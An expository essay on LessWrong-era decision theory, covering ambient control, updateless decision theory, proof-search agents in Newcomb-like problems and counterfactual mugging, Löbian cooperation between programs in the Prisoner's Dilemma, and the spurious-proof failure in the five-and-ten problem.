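Slepnev claimed priority only for his formalization. He said it built on Nesov's idea of ambient control, which built on Dai's updateless decision theory, which built on timeless decision theory, by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nesov's account also begins with Yudkowsky, who suggested that a decision could control the environment through more points than the agent's actual location. Nesov cites a post by Anna Salamon that describes the question this raised, which was what dependencies to write into a problem statement. He credits Dai with the first scheme that infers the dependencies automatically, and Slepnev with an explicit algorithm, first for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and then in general form. Nesov admitted in a comment that he had at first misread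 Dai's theory. In its simple examples, the world programs in effect receive the agent's decisions as parameters, and he had thought this was the whole theory.

Timeless decision theory represents a problem as a causal graph, in which the nodes stand for facts and the arrows for influences. To evaluate an action, one sets a node to the corresponding value, cuts the arrows leading into it, and follows the arrows leading out. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls this "surgically setting" a node. Causal decision theory sets the node for the physical act, whereas timeless decision theory sets a node for the output of the agent's computation, with arrows to everywhere that output matters. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow goes to the choice and another to the prediction, so setting the node to 1 fills the second box and setting it to 2 empties it. Yudkowsky estimated that the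 method, set up correctly, solves 95 percent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature.

The graph works only if it has the right arrows. Without an arrow from the computation to the prediction, it leads to the same bad decision as a single row of the table for world3(). Nesov remarked in a comment that a suitable graph can make a timeless agent agree with any updateless decision. He saw this as a weakness, because the correct answer then comes from whoever drew the graph. In ambient control, the agent starts with only the definitions of the action and the utility, and has to infer how they are connected.

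Cutting the arrows into the decision node gives the graph one advantage over the proof search, because evidence about the node's actual value then no longer affects what follows from setting it to other values. For example, knowing that the agent takes one box doesn't let one infer that taking two boxes yields a billion. The proof search has no equivalent cut, so it depends on the agent not finding a proof of its decision too early.

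### If the output was always determined

An obvious objection to the word "control" is that U() was always going to return the number it returns. In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who similarly objects that a machine can't make choices because "it couldn't have done anything other than what it did".

Nesov raises the question himself and accepts its premise. The output of U() already depends on the decision that A() will reach. That decision is one of the computations that determine the output, not an outside intervention that changes it, and A() usually doesn't know what it will decide before deciding. The sequel goes further and claims that determinism "is what enables control". If the code of A() didn't fix its output, agent2() would have nothing definite to match, and no proof could derive the contents of the box from the agent's action.

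In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov considered an agent that proves that action 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and then takes action 1. By acting, the agent in effect concludes that "U() = 1,000,000" was valid in the first place. Nesov borrowed a line that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had used about Löb's theorem, "You had the mojo all along". He wrote that decision making is about the inability to see a whole theory from its axioms.

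Control requires more than ignorance. A spectator who reasons in a weak system may also be unable to predict A() and may prove the same two implications, but the spectator's conclusions don't make either premise true. A() has control because it lacks a proof of its own output and also supplies the premise. A sceptic can still say that this only describes what choosing is like for a deterministic program and that the agent changes nothing. Nesov would agree that the agent changes nothing, since his account doesn't involve the agent turning one output into another.

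If a decision can settle the output of a fixed program, can it also settle facts of arithmetic? This question came up in the discussion under *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013). In this puzzle, a reliable predictor displays a prime number if it expects the player to take one box and a composite number if it expects the player to take both. An independent lottery has also drawn a number and pays two million if that number is composite. Both displays show 1033, and the player hasn't checked whether 1033 is prime. Because the predictor is reliable, taking both boxes implies that 1033 is composite, so the player seems able to bring about the two million by "trying to ambiently control basic arithmetic", as one reader put it.

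A reply under the post pointed out that the player controls how likely the lottery number is to be composite given that the two numbers match, but not how likely the lottery is to draw a composite number. Suppose the lottery draws 500 primes and 500 composites in 1,000 games. If the player is disposed to take both boxes, the predictor always displays a composite, so matches occur only among the 500 composite draws. If the player is disposed to take one box, matches occur only among the 500 primes. The lottery pays out 500 times in either case.

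The proof-search models lead to the same conclusion more directly. Dividing 1033 by the eleven primes up to 31 shows that it is prime. An agent that can do this calculation has a short proof that 1033 is prime, and it has no control over that fact.

### Which of the two controls the other

The other objection is about who does the controlling. In another LessWrong thread, Nesov gave the example of a short, fixed program that takes no input, runs every possible program on every input, and records each step on an output tape. He held that a mathematician's decision about what to eat for breakfast still controls part of the tape, because one of the recorded programs describes the structure of that decision.

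A reader accepted the logic but questioned describing it as the mathematician controlling the tape. The tape and the physical world both depend on the result of one abstract computation, in which the mathematician's brain selects a breakfast. If the mathematician is that computation, then she controls both, but she also seems to exist in the tape as much as in the world. If she is instead a particular piece of the physical world, saying that she controls the tape is misleading, because the abstract computation controls her as well. The reader allowed that this might be only a "semantic quibble".

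Nesov replied to the first reading, "Sure, you can read it this way", and added that the recording program is very simple and doesn't explicitly contain the mathematician. It takes hard work to find where her decision affects the tape, and the program can be run without finding it. The dependence belongs to a way of interpreting the program. He then applied the same view to ordinary causal control. A description of her own world mentions her explicitly, whereas in the recording program she has to be inferred, and he called this difference syntactic.

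The reply leaves open whether a person is a computation or a body, but the formal models don't depend on the answer. A version of the problem still arises in them because provable equality is symmetric. If S proves that A() and agent2() return the same value, then it proves "agent2() = 1 implies world2() = 1,000,000" whenever it proves the corresponding statement about A(). The theorem doesn't establish that the prediction follows the choice rather than the reverse. The two programs differ in how they compute their output. A() returns 1 because it has compared the implications for its actions and found that 1 gives the highest utility, while agent2() may return 1 without evaluating payoffs.

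## What the agent optimizes, and where observations enter

The agent never runs U(). It only proves statements about the number U() returns, and it could do the same for a number that no program returns. Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* therefore replaces both programs with definitions in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic or set theory. He adds two symbols to the language of S, A for the agent's actual action and U for the actual utility, and axioms that define them. A moral argument then has the form "A = a implies U = u".

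Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference, although a preference normally ranks outcomes and this definition only specifies a single number. Two definitions of the same number can pose very different problems. In Newcomb's problem, U is 1,000,000 for an agent that takes one box. The axiom "U = 1,000,000" defines the same number but leaves the agent nothing to decide. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post had objected that many programs compute the same thing, and that an agent with limited resources may prove more about one than about another. Nesov agreed that the definition matters and held that the number itself doesn't matter at all.

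### Actions as text

If the agent is a program, the axiom for A comes from its code. There is a formula w(x) that even a weak system of arithmetic can prove when x is the number the agent returns and refute when x is any other number. The axiom is w(A). If the agent returns 1, S proves w(1), and because a program has only one output, S also proves "A = 1".

A and 1 are provably the same number, but the agent can perform only 1, because it recognizes its possible actions as text and does not work out what the text denotes. Nesov gave an example in which the strings "2+2" and "5" both make the agent pull the second lever, while "4" does nothing, even though 2+2 equals 4. The string "A" likewise does nothing, even though A equals 1.

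A moral argument, such as the theorem "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000", has to contain both kinds of expression. It needs A because S derives U only from A or from things it can prove equal to A, and it needs "1" because that is the only one of the two that the agent can carry out.

### The utility function as a result of the search

Decision theorists usually start from a function that assigns a utility to each action, but Nesov's agent has to find one. Nesov calls F a utility function if the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can also prove, for each possible action a, that F(a) equals some particular number. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. Without the second condition, a function that equals U everywhere would qualify, but it wouldn't help an agent that doesn't know the value of U.

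Two utility functions can't assign different utilities to the same possible action, for the same reason that the agent finds no conflicting theorems in Newcomb's problem. This again requires enough room below the proof limit. The definitions of A and U therefore determine F even for actions that the agent never takes, although the actual values of A and U fix it at only one point. Once the agent has its moral arguments, it no longer needs the axioms for U, because one of the arguments concerns the action it will take and, together with the definition of A, determines U.

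*Controlling Constant Programs* had described ambient control only for programs. This generality extends it, so U can now depend on a real number or an infinite set. A reader gave the example of Newton's laws, which set theory can express although, he said, they aren't computable. An agent could still derive the conservation of energy from them and use it. The world doesn't have to be deterministic either, because control relies only on the step from a definition to what it defines. Nesov concluded that nothing is exempt from ambient control in principle, although many definitions are constant with respect to a particular agent.

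The reader who had objected to programs thought that logical theories removed much of the arbitrariness, but noticed that there were still many deductive systems to choose from. Nesov said he wouldn't settle the choice of S. He also didn't formalize when the agent should stop proving and act, which was the first open problem on his list.

### Utilities that no program computes

The choice of S can determine what the agent does. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2010), gave an example in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*. Action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. Either way, the agent gets 1 more if anyone ever proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A program that computes this utility would have to search for such a proof and would never finish if there is none, but an axiom can define the utility without any search.

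Action 2 is better, but an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't prove whether it will get the extra 1. It finds no theorem that assigns an exact utility to either action, so it falls back on its default. If the agent reasoned in set theory, which proves Peano arithmetic consistent, it would prove utilities of exactly 5 and 10 and take action 2. But the same problem returns if the extra payment depends on the consistency of set theory instead.

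Nesov proposed accepting weaker theorems. The agent can prove that action 1 yields 5 or 6 and that action 2 yields 10 or 11, so action 2 is clearly better. Another commenter then changed the payments. Action 1 pays 5, plus 6 if anyone ever proves P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Action 2 pays 10, plus 5 if anyone proves P = NP. Action 1 now yields 5 or 11, and action 2 yields 10 or 15. The commenter thought action 1 was probably preferable, even though action 2 has the higher minimum and maximum. Most computer scientists would expect any eventual proof to show that P ≠ NP, in which case action 1 pays 11 and action 2 pays 10. Comparing the ranges misses this because they don't show which outcomes occur together. Comparing ranges settles Slepnev's case, but the general case needs some way of weighing unproven mathematical statements,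 which the proof search was supposed to avoid.

The same gap appears in a more ambitious proposal, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011). Dai's agent has preferences about how world programs run, but we don't know which program describes our physics, and it seems hard to recognize a human or a paperclip in an arbitrary program's run. The post suggests defining utility through the universal prior, which gives each finite string of bits the probability that a randomly chosen program prints it, with short programs more likely than long ones. U could be the probability of a string that describes a paperclip. No program can compute this probability, but the agent's decision can influence it, because some of the programs that contribute to it contain the agent.

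The post predicted that a sufficiently powerful AI with this utility would reshape the world until it looked like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible, and warned readers not to try this with descriptions of human happiness. A commenter doubted that the string would pick out the right objects, because the physical state of a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored in it, and locating the string may take more data than describing both the universe and the string. Either way, a proof search would need at least provable bounds on U for each action. The proposal has no method for finding these bounds and assumes a "powerful math intuition device", much like the module that Dai had left unspecified.

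Another LessWrong user wondered how far such control could reach. If a program calls A(), halts if the answer is 1 and otherwise runs forever, then A() controls whether the program halts, and therefore controls one of a halting oracle's answers. A() also affects Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, because the constant's digits encode all of the oracle's answers. A stronger oracle can answer halting questions about programs that consult the first oracle, a still stronger one can do the same for programs that consult the second, and so on up the arithmetical hierarchy. Each oracle's answers depend on those of the oracle below, so the agent seemed to control the entire hierarchy.

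This alarmed the user, who had expected the first oracle to shield the higher ones from the agent. Paul Christiano, whose ideas had helped to inspire the 2011 proposal, saw no problem, and the user's confusion mostly disappeared. Nesov added that, in practice, an agent controls something only if it can predict how its possible actions would affect that thing. The program that stops on 1 easily meets this condition, because "A() = 1 implies that the program halts" has a short proof. A commenter on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* still did not know how to go further and make an updateless agent care about all possible mathematical structures.

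### A table instead of an answer

An agent without inputs observes nothing, so it isn't obvious what "updateless" could mean for it. Dai's original algorithm did take an input, and looked for the best output for that input. He had assumed that outputs chosen one at a time would add up to the best overall strategy. They need not, and he corrected the theory in a version called UDT1.1. In McAllister's statement of it, the algorithm first finds the mapping f from inputs to outputs with the greatest value of

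EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · V(E),

where M(f, E) is now the probability of the execution histories E if the algorithm implements f. This calculation does not depend on the input. Only afterwards does the algorithm look at its input X and return f(X).

A small game from a later LessWrong discussion shows why the change matters. Two players sit in separate rooms, and an experimenter tells each of them to press button 1 or button 2. Each player wins 500 if both obey, 100 if only one obeys, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that both players run the same program, and that the experimenter tells one to press 1 and the other to press 2. The program has four possible strategies:

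| When told 1 | When told 2 | Each player wins |
|---|---|---|
| press 1 | press 2 | 500 |
| press 1 | press 1 | 100 |
| press 2 | press 2 | 100 |
| press 2 | press 1 | 0 |

When the program receives input 1, pressing 1 does not by itself determine the payoff, which is 500 or 100 depending on what the same program does on input 2. Each complete strategy has a definite payoff, so there is a natural proof of that payoff.

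The proof-search agent can therefore keep the same simple code. A() takes no input and returns a number that encodes a whole table from observations to actions. U() describes the situations in which the agent observes something, and looks up the action for each one in the table. With k actions and m possible observations there are kᵐ tables, so the search becomes much longer. The agent is updateless because observations occur only inside U(), where they select entries from the table, and so never remove a branch from A()'s calculation.

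### Paying after the coin has landed

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced the standard example. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives you 10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money. As a world program, the problem looks like this:

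```
def U():
    table = decode(A())
    heads = 10000 if table["tails"] == "pay" else 0
    tails = -100 if table["tails"] == "pay" else 0
    return (heads + tails) / 2
```

If the entry for tails is "pay", the heads branch yields 10,000, the tails branch yields −100, and U() returns 4,950. If the entry is "refuse", both branches yield 0. The agent proves "pay implies U() = 4,950" and "refuse implies U() = 0", and returns the table with "pay" as its entry for tails. An agent that first updated on seeing tails would drop the heads branch, compare −100 with 0, and refuse.

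The factor of one half stays in U() whatever the agent observes. A commenter asked cousin_it whether such weights weren't just probabilities, and he asked what they would be probabilities of. An algorithm that sorts the list (1, 3, 2) is in every universe that runs it, and there is no fact about which one it is "really" in. In the model, the weights are part of the agent's preferences. An agent might instead value the product of the amounts of chocolate in two worlds, which has no weights to interpret as probabilities.

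Another reader worried that a blackjack player would have to think about the cards drawn in other universes. Usually the player wouldn't. Suppose each observation o occurs in one branch, with weight w(o), and the payoff v there depends only on the table's entry for o:

U = Σ w(o) · v(o, f(o)).

Changing one entry then changes only one term, so the best table contains the best action for each branch considered alone. An updating agent would choose the same actions. The same reader said that nobody should buy a lottery ticket known to be a loser because the seller would also have offered a winning one. Under the best table, the agent doesn't buy the losing ticket, since buying it improves no other branch. The coin case is different because the payoff on heads depends on the entry for tails.

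The model doesn't establish that anyone ought to pay. To make the problem harder, Nesov stipulated that the coin lands tails in almost every world and that the predictor never returns, so paying brings no benefit in reality. Someone who therefore stops caring about heads would write a U() that returns only the tails payoff, and the same agent program would refuse. Under the U() above, paying sacrifices nothing, because it yields 4,950 and refusing yields 0. A later LessWrong post made this point by imagining a predictor that asks for utility instead of money. An updateless agent can't give any up, because whatever it does maximizes its utility.

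The result also depends on which predictors U() contains. One commenter invented No-mega, who gives 10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first predictor. If No-mega has weight p and the original predictor has weight 1 − p, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better as long as p is below 99/299, or about 0.33. (A reader who did this calculation got 9/29, apparently by entering the payment as 1,000 instead of 100.)

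The table does not protect the agent from what it learns by proving theorems. Suppose a digit of π replaces the coin, with even for heads and odd for tails, and U() returns the payoff for the actual digit instead of an average. Suppose also that the digit is odd. If the agent can prove this within the limit, it finds "pay implies U() = −100" and "refuse implies U() = 0", and it refuses. If the digit is too hard to compute, the agent still proves that refusing yields 0, finds no theorem about paying, and also refuses. Someone who thought odd and even equally likely would value paying at 4,950, but U() no longer contains the probability of one half used to calculate that value.

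Thirteen years later, Dai commented on the 2010 discussion that UDT1.1 "is not updateless with regard to logical facts". He thought the agent should be, but said that how to achieve this without causing other difficulties was an open problem. The agent proves these facts while it is still choosing the table, so a bigger table would not help.

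## How the agent recognizes copies of itself that are written differently

If U() depends on the decision only through visible calls to A(), the agent can replace those calls with each possible action, run the result and choose the action that gives the highest utility, without proving anything. A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proposed this. For Newcomb's problem, it means running two very short programs instead of checking an astronomical number of strings. Slepnev replied that the reader was "not completely wrong", but that a world may depend on the agent's output in ways that are hard to see. The reader then offered a more careful version, in which the agent writes a small program for each action k that always returns k, runs the world with that program in the agent's place, and returns the best k. This still requires knowing every place where the world contains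 the agent.

### Substitution finds only what looks like the agent

Suppose U() contains the code of A() in place of the call to A(). The agent can still search the text of U() for its own code and replace it with a constant, but renaming one variable in the copy makes the search fail. A programmer could make the search ignore variable names, then comments, then the order of independent lines, but each rule would handle only one of the unlimited ways to rewrite a program. In world2(), the predictor agent2() shares only its output with A(), and *Controlling Constant Programs* notes that searching for the agent's code misses it, as does searching for a call to A().

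Dmytry, a commenter on cousin_it's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), doubted that an agent ever faces this difficulty, because Newcomb's problem states that the predictor predicts you rather than describing a brain simulation neuron by neuron and leaving you to notice whose brain it is. If a problem did come in that form, Dmytry suggested, the agent could first run a prover to replace disguised copies with the symbol A(), then solve the simplified problem without using any knowledge of its own code. The first point is true of textbook problems, whose writers have already found the copies. The suggestion still relies on substitution, but the prover must first prove that A() and the disguised program return the same value.

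### Proving that two programs return the same value

Such a proof can be short even when the two programs take an enormous number of steps. The agent program described earlier goes through all strings of at most N symbols and remembers only the best theorem so far. Here is a predictor that keeps every theorem and chooses at the end:

```
def agent2():
    found = [(minus infinity, 0)]
    for each string s of at most N symbols, shortest first:
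        if s is a proof in S of "A() = a implies U() = u":
            add the pair (u, a) to the end of found
    return the action in the first pair with the greatest u
```

U() is now world2(). The predictor needs the source code of A() and of world2(), and world2() contains the predictor. Kleene's recursion theorem also allows programs to refer to each other in this way.

S can prove that the two programs agree by induction on the number of strings examined. The induction shows that, after each string, A()'s best utility is the largest u in the list, and its best action is the action in the first pair with that u.

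1. Before the search starts, A() holds minus infinity and 0, and so does the list.
2. A string that does not prove a theorem of the right form changes nothing in either program.
3. If a string proves a utility above the best so far, A() stores it, and the new pair becomes the only one in the list with the greatest u.
4. If a string proves a utility that is no higher, A() ignores it, and the first pair with the greatest u stays the same.

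The claim therefore holds after the last string, and the programs return the same action. The proof covers every string at once, so a larger N lengthens it by only a few digits. The proof also doesn't establish which action the programs return, which is important because a short proof of the agent's own decision would make spurious proofs possible.

With the equality available, the proof for taking both boxes goes like this:

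```
1. A() = agent2()                      by the induction above
2. A() = 2                             assumption
3. agent2() = 2                        from 1 and 2
4. box2 = 0                            from 3
5. world2() = 1000                     from 2, 4 and box1 = 1000
6. A() = 2 implies world2() = 1000     from 2 to 5
```

Assuming "A() = 1" instead gives agent2() = 1, so the second box is full and the payoff is 1,000,000. The agent finds both theorems and takes one box. If the equality takes e symbols to prove and the remaining lines take m, the agent has no natural proof for either action when e + m exceeds N, and it returns its default. Substitution would still have produced an answer, but nothing would have shown that the answer ignored the predictor.

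One participant in the 2010 discussion asked where the knowledge that two agents are identical is supposed to be located, and suspected that the agents would need modal logic to discover it. Slepnev answered that the fact has to follow from the program as a whole, which he called a very strong but satisfiable condition. Proving things about proofs doesn't require a special logic, since a proof checker with strong enough axioms is enough.

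### Where recognition stops

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it returns the same value as A(). For any program P, there is another program that runs P, discards its output, and then does what A() does. This new program returns what A() returns if and only if P stops. A general test for equality would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

If two programs without inputs both stop and return the same number, S can always prove that they agree by tracing both runs, so the only obstacle is the proof's length. Suppose the predictor first checks whether any string of at most K symbols is a proof of "0 = 1" in S. It returns 2 if it finds one, and otherwise runs the code of A(). Anyone who trusts S can see that this predictor agrees with A(), but the obvious proof in S has to check all those strings, and K may be far greater than N. In the discussion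 of his earlier post, Slepnev said he would be amazed if S could prove that it has no contradiction of a given length with a proof shorter than that length.

Two programs that take inputs can agree on every input even though S has no proof that they do. Let f return 1 on every input, and let g return 2 if its input encodes a proof of "0 = 1" in S and 1 otherwise. If S is consistent, f and g agree on every input. But a proof in S that they always agree would also yield a proof in S that S is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if S is consistent.

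A proof search with a length limit can miss even an obvious fact. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof, in k characters or fewer, that its opponent will defect. Against a program whose only instruction is to defect, the agent cooperates when k is 10, because no proof of the opponent's defection fits into ten characters. When k is a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

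The same example shows that programs with nearly identical texts can behave differently. Suppose action 1 yields utility 5, action 2 yields utility 10, and the proof for action 2 is longer. A proof-search agent whose limit lies between the two proof lengths returns 1, while an agent with a higher limit returns 2. Search order can also matter. If both actions yield 10, an agent that keeps the first theorem with the highest utility may return 1, while one that searches the strings in reverse order may return 2. Even when agents with different limits return the same action, S can't easily prove that they do. It would have to prove that the additional strings searched by the agent with the higher limit contain no theorem with a higher utility, and S has no short proof of this.

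### Cooperating without equal code

Agents that play a game against each other can avoid this difficulty if their programs look for agreement directly. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld describes a setting in which each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. Without access to the code, he says, it makes no difference whether a program cooperates immediately or runs in circles ten times first, but the difference can matter when the programs read each other's code.

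The simplest program that achieves cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Slepnev's *loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) proves that two copies of this program form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But if two people write the same idea differently, their programs defect against each other, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out. Adding a list of acceptable variants helps only with the variants someone thought to include.

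Slepnev, posting as Cousin it, had offered a replacement in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). He was formalizing a strategy of Yudkowsky's: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. His two programs look like this:

```
def A():
    if a proof in S_A, within A's limit, shows A() = B():
        return cooperate
    return defect

def B():
    if a proof in S_B, within B's limit, shows A() = B():
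        return cooperate
    return defect
```

Each program knows both source codes. The formal systems S_A and S_B and the limits may differ. Slepnev imagined one program written by humans and the other by an alien civilization. He presented his solution as tentative, having studied the logic for only four days.

### The argument with its length limits

Mutual cooperation looks circular, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the outputs match. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity, but its usual proof doesn't account for proof length. The version that Cousin it posted on LessWrong's wiki adds six length limits, n₁ to n₆, each much larger than the one before and all smaller than either program's limit. He wrote out the steps for a single program and explained how to adapt them to two.

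Let E be the statement "A() = B()". Let □₁P mean that S_A and S_B both prove P in at most n₁ symbols, and likewise for □₂ to □₆. The argument needs a statement K that is provably equivalent to "□₁K implies E". A technique like quining can produce such a statement.

```
 1. K is equivalent to (□₁K implies E)     construction of K
 2. □₆E implies E                          from the code of A() and B()
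 3. K implies (□₁K implies E)              from 1
 4. □₂(K implies (□₁K implies E))          both systems prove line 3
 5. □₁K implies □₃(□₁K implies E)          from 4
 6. □₁K implies (□₄□₁K implies □₅E)        from 5
 7. □₁K implies □₂□₁K                      by checking the proofs of K
 8. □₁K implies □₅E                        from 6 and 7, since n₂ < n₄
 9. □₁K implies E                          from 8 and 2, since n₅ < n₆
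10. K                                      from 9 and 1
11. □₁K                                    both systems prove line 10
12. E                                      from 9 and 11
```

Line 2 holds because both programs search at least as far as n₆. If both systems have a proof of E that short, both programs find one and cooperate, so their outputs match. Lines 5 and 6 join proofs. A proof of K, followed by the proof of line 3, yields a proof of "□₁K implies E". Adding a proof of □₁K then yields a proof of E. Each joined proof is longer than its parts, so the limits have to grow. Line 7 holds because a system can confirm that a given proof exists by writing it out and checking it.

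The crucial step is line 11, which requires n₁ to be larger than the length of the derivation of K in lines 1 to 10. A reader asked whether this might force n₁ above the programs' limits, because the derivation mentions all of these numbers. Slepnev had only what he called a very rough argument that it does not. The derivation's length grows with the length of the numbers' descriptions, not with their values, and a short expression can describe an enormous number. So n₁ can be larger than the derivation's length and still be far below the limits.

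Given line 11, line 8 guarantees that both systems have a proof of E with at most n₅ symbols. Both searches find it, so both programs cooperate. Slepnev guessed that the proof would have a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. A reader estimated that a home computer could search proofs up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. Slepnev agreed that no machine could find the proof by brute force.

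### What each program must prove about the other

Line 2 is the only line that depends on how the programs work. S_A must prove from B()'s code that B() examines every proof in S_B up to n₆ and cooperates if one of them proves E, and S_B must prove the same about A(). If B() tries shortcuts before its exhaustive search, S_A only has to prove that B() either cooperates or goes on to the full search. The other lines require each system to reason correctly about joining and checking proofs in both systems, which the systems logicians normally use can do.

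Neither system has to prove that the other is sound. One reader argued that A() could reach the result more easily by using the fact that B() cooperates only when the outputs really match. Slepnev replied that A() can't use this fact, because it has no proof that B()'s proof checker is correct.

The programs can therefore differ in ways that would stop two utility maximizers from recognizing each other as copies. Each program looks for a single statement and examines every proof up to its limit, so the search order doesn't affect the result, and a higher limit does no harm. This holds only if the programs don't stop early when they find some other theorem. If B() could do that, S_A would have to prove which theorem B() finds first. Slepnev tried to avoid the exhaustive search and failed.

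Against an opponent that always defects, which readers called a Defection Rock, A() defects too, so "A() = B()" is true. If A() found a proof of this equality within its limit, it would cooperate and the equality would be false, so no such proof exists if S_A is sound. The equality can be proved by tracing both runs, but that proof is too long for A() to find, and failing to find it protects A() from exploitation. The search is finite, so A() always returns a move. One reader had concluded that the program would freeze without returning anything, arguing that A() would recognize the equality and therefore cooperate, which is inconsistent.

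Against an opponent that always cooperates, the program also cooperates, although defecting would give it more utility. It can prove that finding a proof of E would make the outputs match, so by the same Löb-style argument it finds one. Nesov proposed that the program first look for a proof that it defects while the opponent cooperates. A reader noticed that this undermines line 2, because the systems would then also have to prove that the first search fails. The suggested fix was to set the first search's limit far enough below the second's that proofs in the second search can check every string in the first.

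Nesov also described programs that coordinate without first computing their own outputs. In the version under cousin_it's post on LessWrong, A() and B() both search for a proof that A() = Foo() and B() = Bar(). If they find one, A() returns the output of Foo() and B() returns the output of Bar(). Neither program needs to prove anything specific about those outputs.

One proposal to save computing time made cooperation depend on the source text again. Each program would receive a proof along with the opponent's code and would only have to check the proof, not search for one. The proof would have to show that the opponent cooperates whenever the proof it receives passes the opponent's own check. Slepnev pointed out that programmers can write this self-referential check in many incompatible ways that differ only in syntax. The proposer conceded that such programs would cooperate only with opponents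 whose code was similar enough.

### How different may two cooperators be?

When Slepnev began to turn these results into a paper in 2012, he had trouble stating what the proof search adds. He wanted to claim that programs using it still cooperate after minor changes to the code. But if a minor change is one that preserves a program's behaviour against every opponent, the same is true of the program that compares source codes. Altering a comment in one of two copies may stop them from cooperating with each other, but the change would then not count as minor, because it affects behaviour.

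He solved this in *loebian cooperation version 2* by defining a class of programs, Coop(N), with two conditions. Each program now receives its opponent's code as input, so A(B) is A's move against B.

1. If A cooperates with any program B, then B cooperates with A.
2. A formal system T proves in at most N symbols that, for any B, A cooperates with B if T has a proof of "A(B) = B(A)" no longer than F(N).

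F(N) is a larger limit that depends on N. Any two programs in the class cooperate with each other, and the first condition prevents any opponent from exploiting them. The class includes different implementations of the same search, programs with a slightly higher limit, and programs that reason in a stronger system than T. They all have a short proof of how they respond to a proof of agreement.

The draft relied on a length-limited version of Löb's theorem that Slepnev had stated but not yet proved there. A reader found that his symbol counts left out the text needed to join two proofs, and that an inefficient formal system might make the proofs grow much faster than he had assumed. Slepnev accepted both corrections and thought that a more general bound would account for the joining text.

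*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* traces its program FairBot back to Slepnev's 2010 post. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, instead of a proof that the two outputs are equal. Critch and colleagues study agents of this kind and stress that the two programs can even be written in different programming languages. They also mention Oesterheld's alternative, in which programs simulate each other instead of proving theorems. Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation, but Critch and colleagues think a well-designed proof search can be more efficient.

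### A small random chance of error

Dmytry also suggested that the utility maximizer assume that, with some small probability, it will do something other than what it decided. Then no action is impossible, and a proof that the agent won't take an action no longer makes absurd claims about that action true. The agent could compare the expected utility given each action, including the ones it would take only by mistake.

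cousin_it asked how many independent sources of error the world contains. Take Newcomb's problem and suppose that the agent and the predictor each normally return 1, but return 2 by mistake with probability 0.01. If they share one source of error, they always make the mistake together. Given action 1, the payoff is 1,000,000, and given action 2, it is 1,000. The comparison favours one box, but only because whoever wrote the world program connected both copies to the same source. In Slepnev's view, this amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

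If the errors are independent, a mistake by the agent is no evidence about the prediction. The second box is full with probability 0.99 whether the agent takes one box or both, so the expected payoff is 990,000 for one box and 991,000 for both. The agent prefers both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

Dmytry answered that every real agent has some uncorrelated randomness in its output, and that a theory that can't handle it is in trouble. Slepnev said that the proof-search agents can handle it, because a physical copy of the algorithm still usually does what the algorithm returns. He doubted whether the noise could replace the logical reasoning. With independent errors, a pair of programs that normally return 1 earns 990,010 on average, and a pair that normally return 2 earns 10,990. To use this comparison, the agent has to know that the predictor normally gives the same answer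 it does, and the noise doesn't help it prove that.

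## How a valid proof can lead the agent to the worse action

The agent built earlier is safe from spurious proofs because it searches every proof up to its limit and keeps the highest utility it finds. An agent that stops sooner can fail at a much easier task than Newcomb's problem, the five-and-ten problem:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

This world contains no predictor and no disguised copies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the same choice as choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Action 2 is better, and the natural proofs of "A() = 1 implies U() = 5" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 10" take only a few lines.

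Suppose the agent acts on the first complete comparison it finds:

```
def A():
    value = an empty table
    for each string s, shortest first:
        if s is a proof in S of "A() = a implies U() = u":
            if value has no entry for a:
                value[a] = u
        if value has entries for both 1 and 2:
            return the action with the greater value
```

This looks like a harmless way to save time, since one theorem per action seems to be all that a comparison needs. *Decision Theories*, a LessWrong series that the user orthonormal began in March 2012, calls this approach naive decision theory and sets two possible runs of it side by side. With payoffs of 5 and 10, they look like this:

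| | Theorem about action 1 | Theorem about action 2 | Action taken | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended run | U() = 5 | U() = 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Misled run | U() = 5 | U() = 0 | 1 | 5 |

Both theorems in the misled run are true. The agent returns 1, so the theorem about action 2 is true because its premise is false. The agent also gets 5, as the theorem about action 1 implies. S can therefore be sound, and the agent will see nothing afterwards that reveals its mistake.

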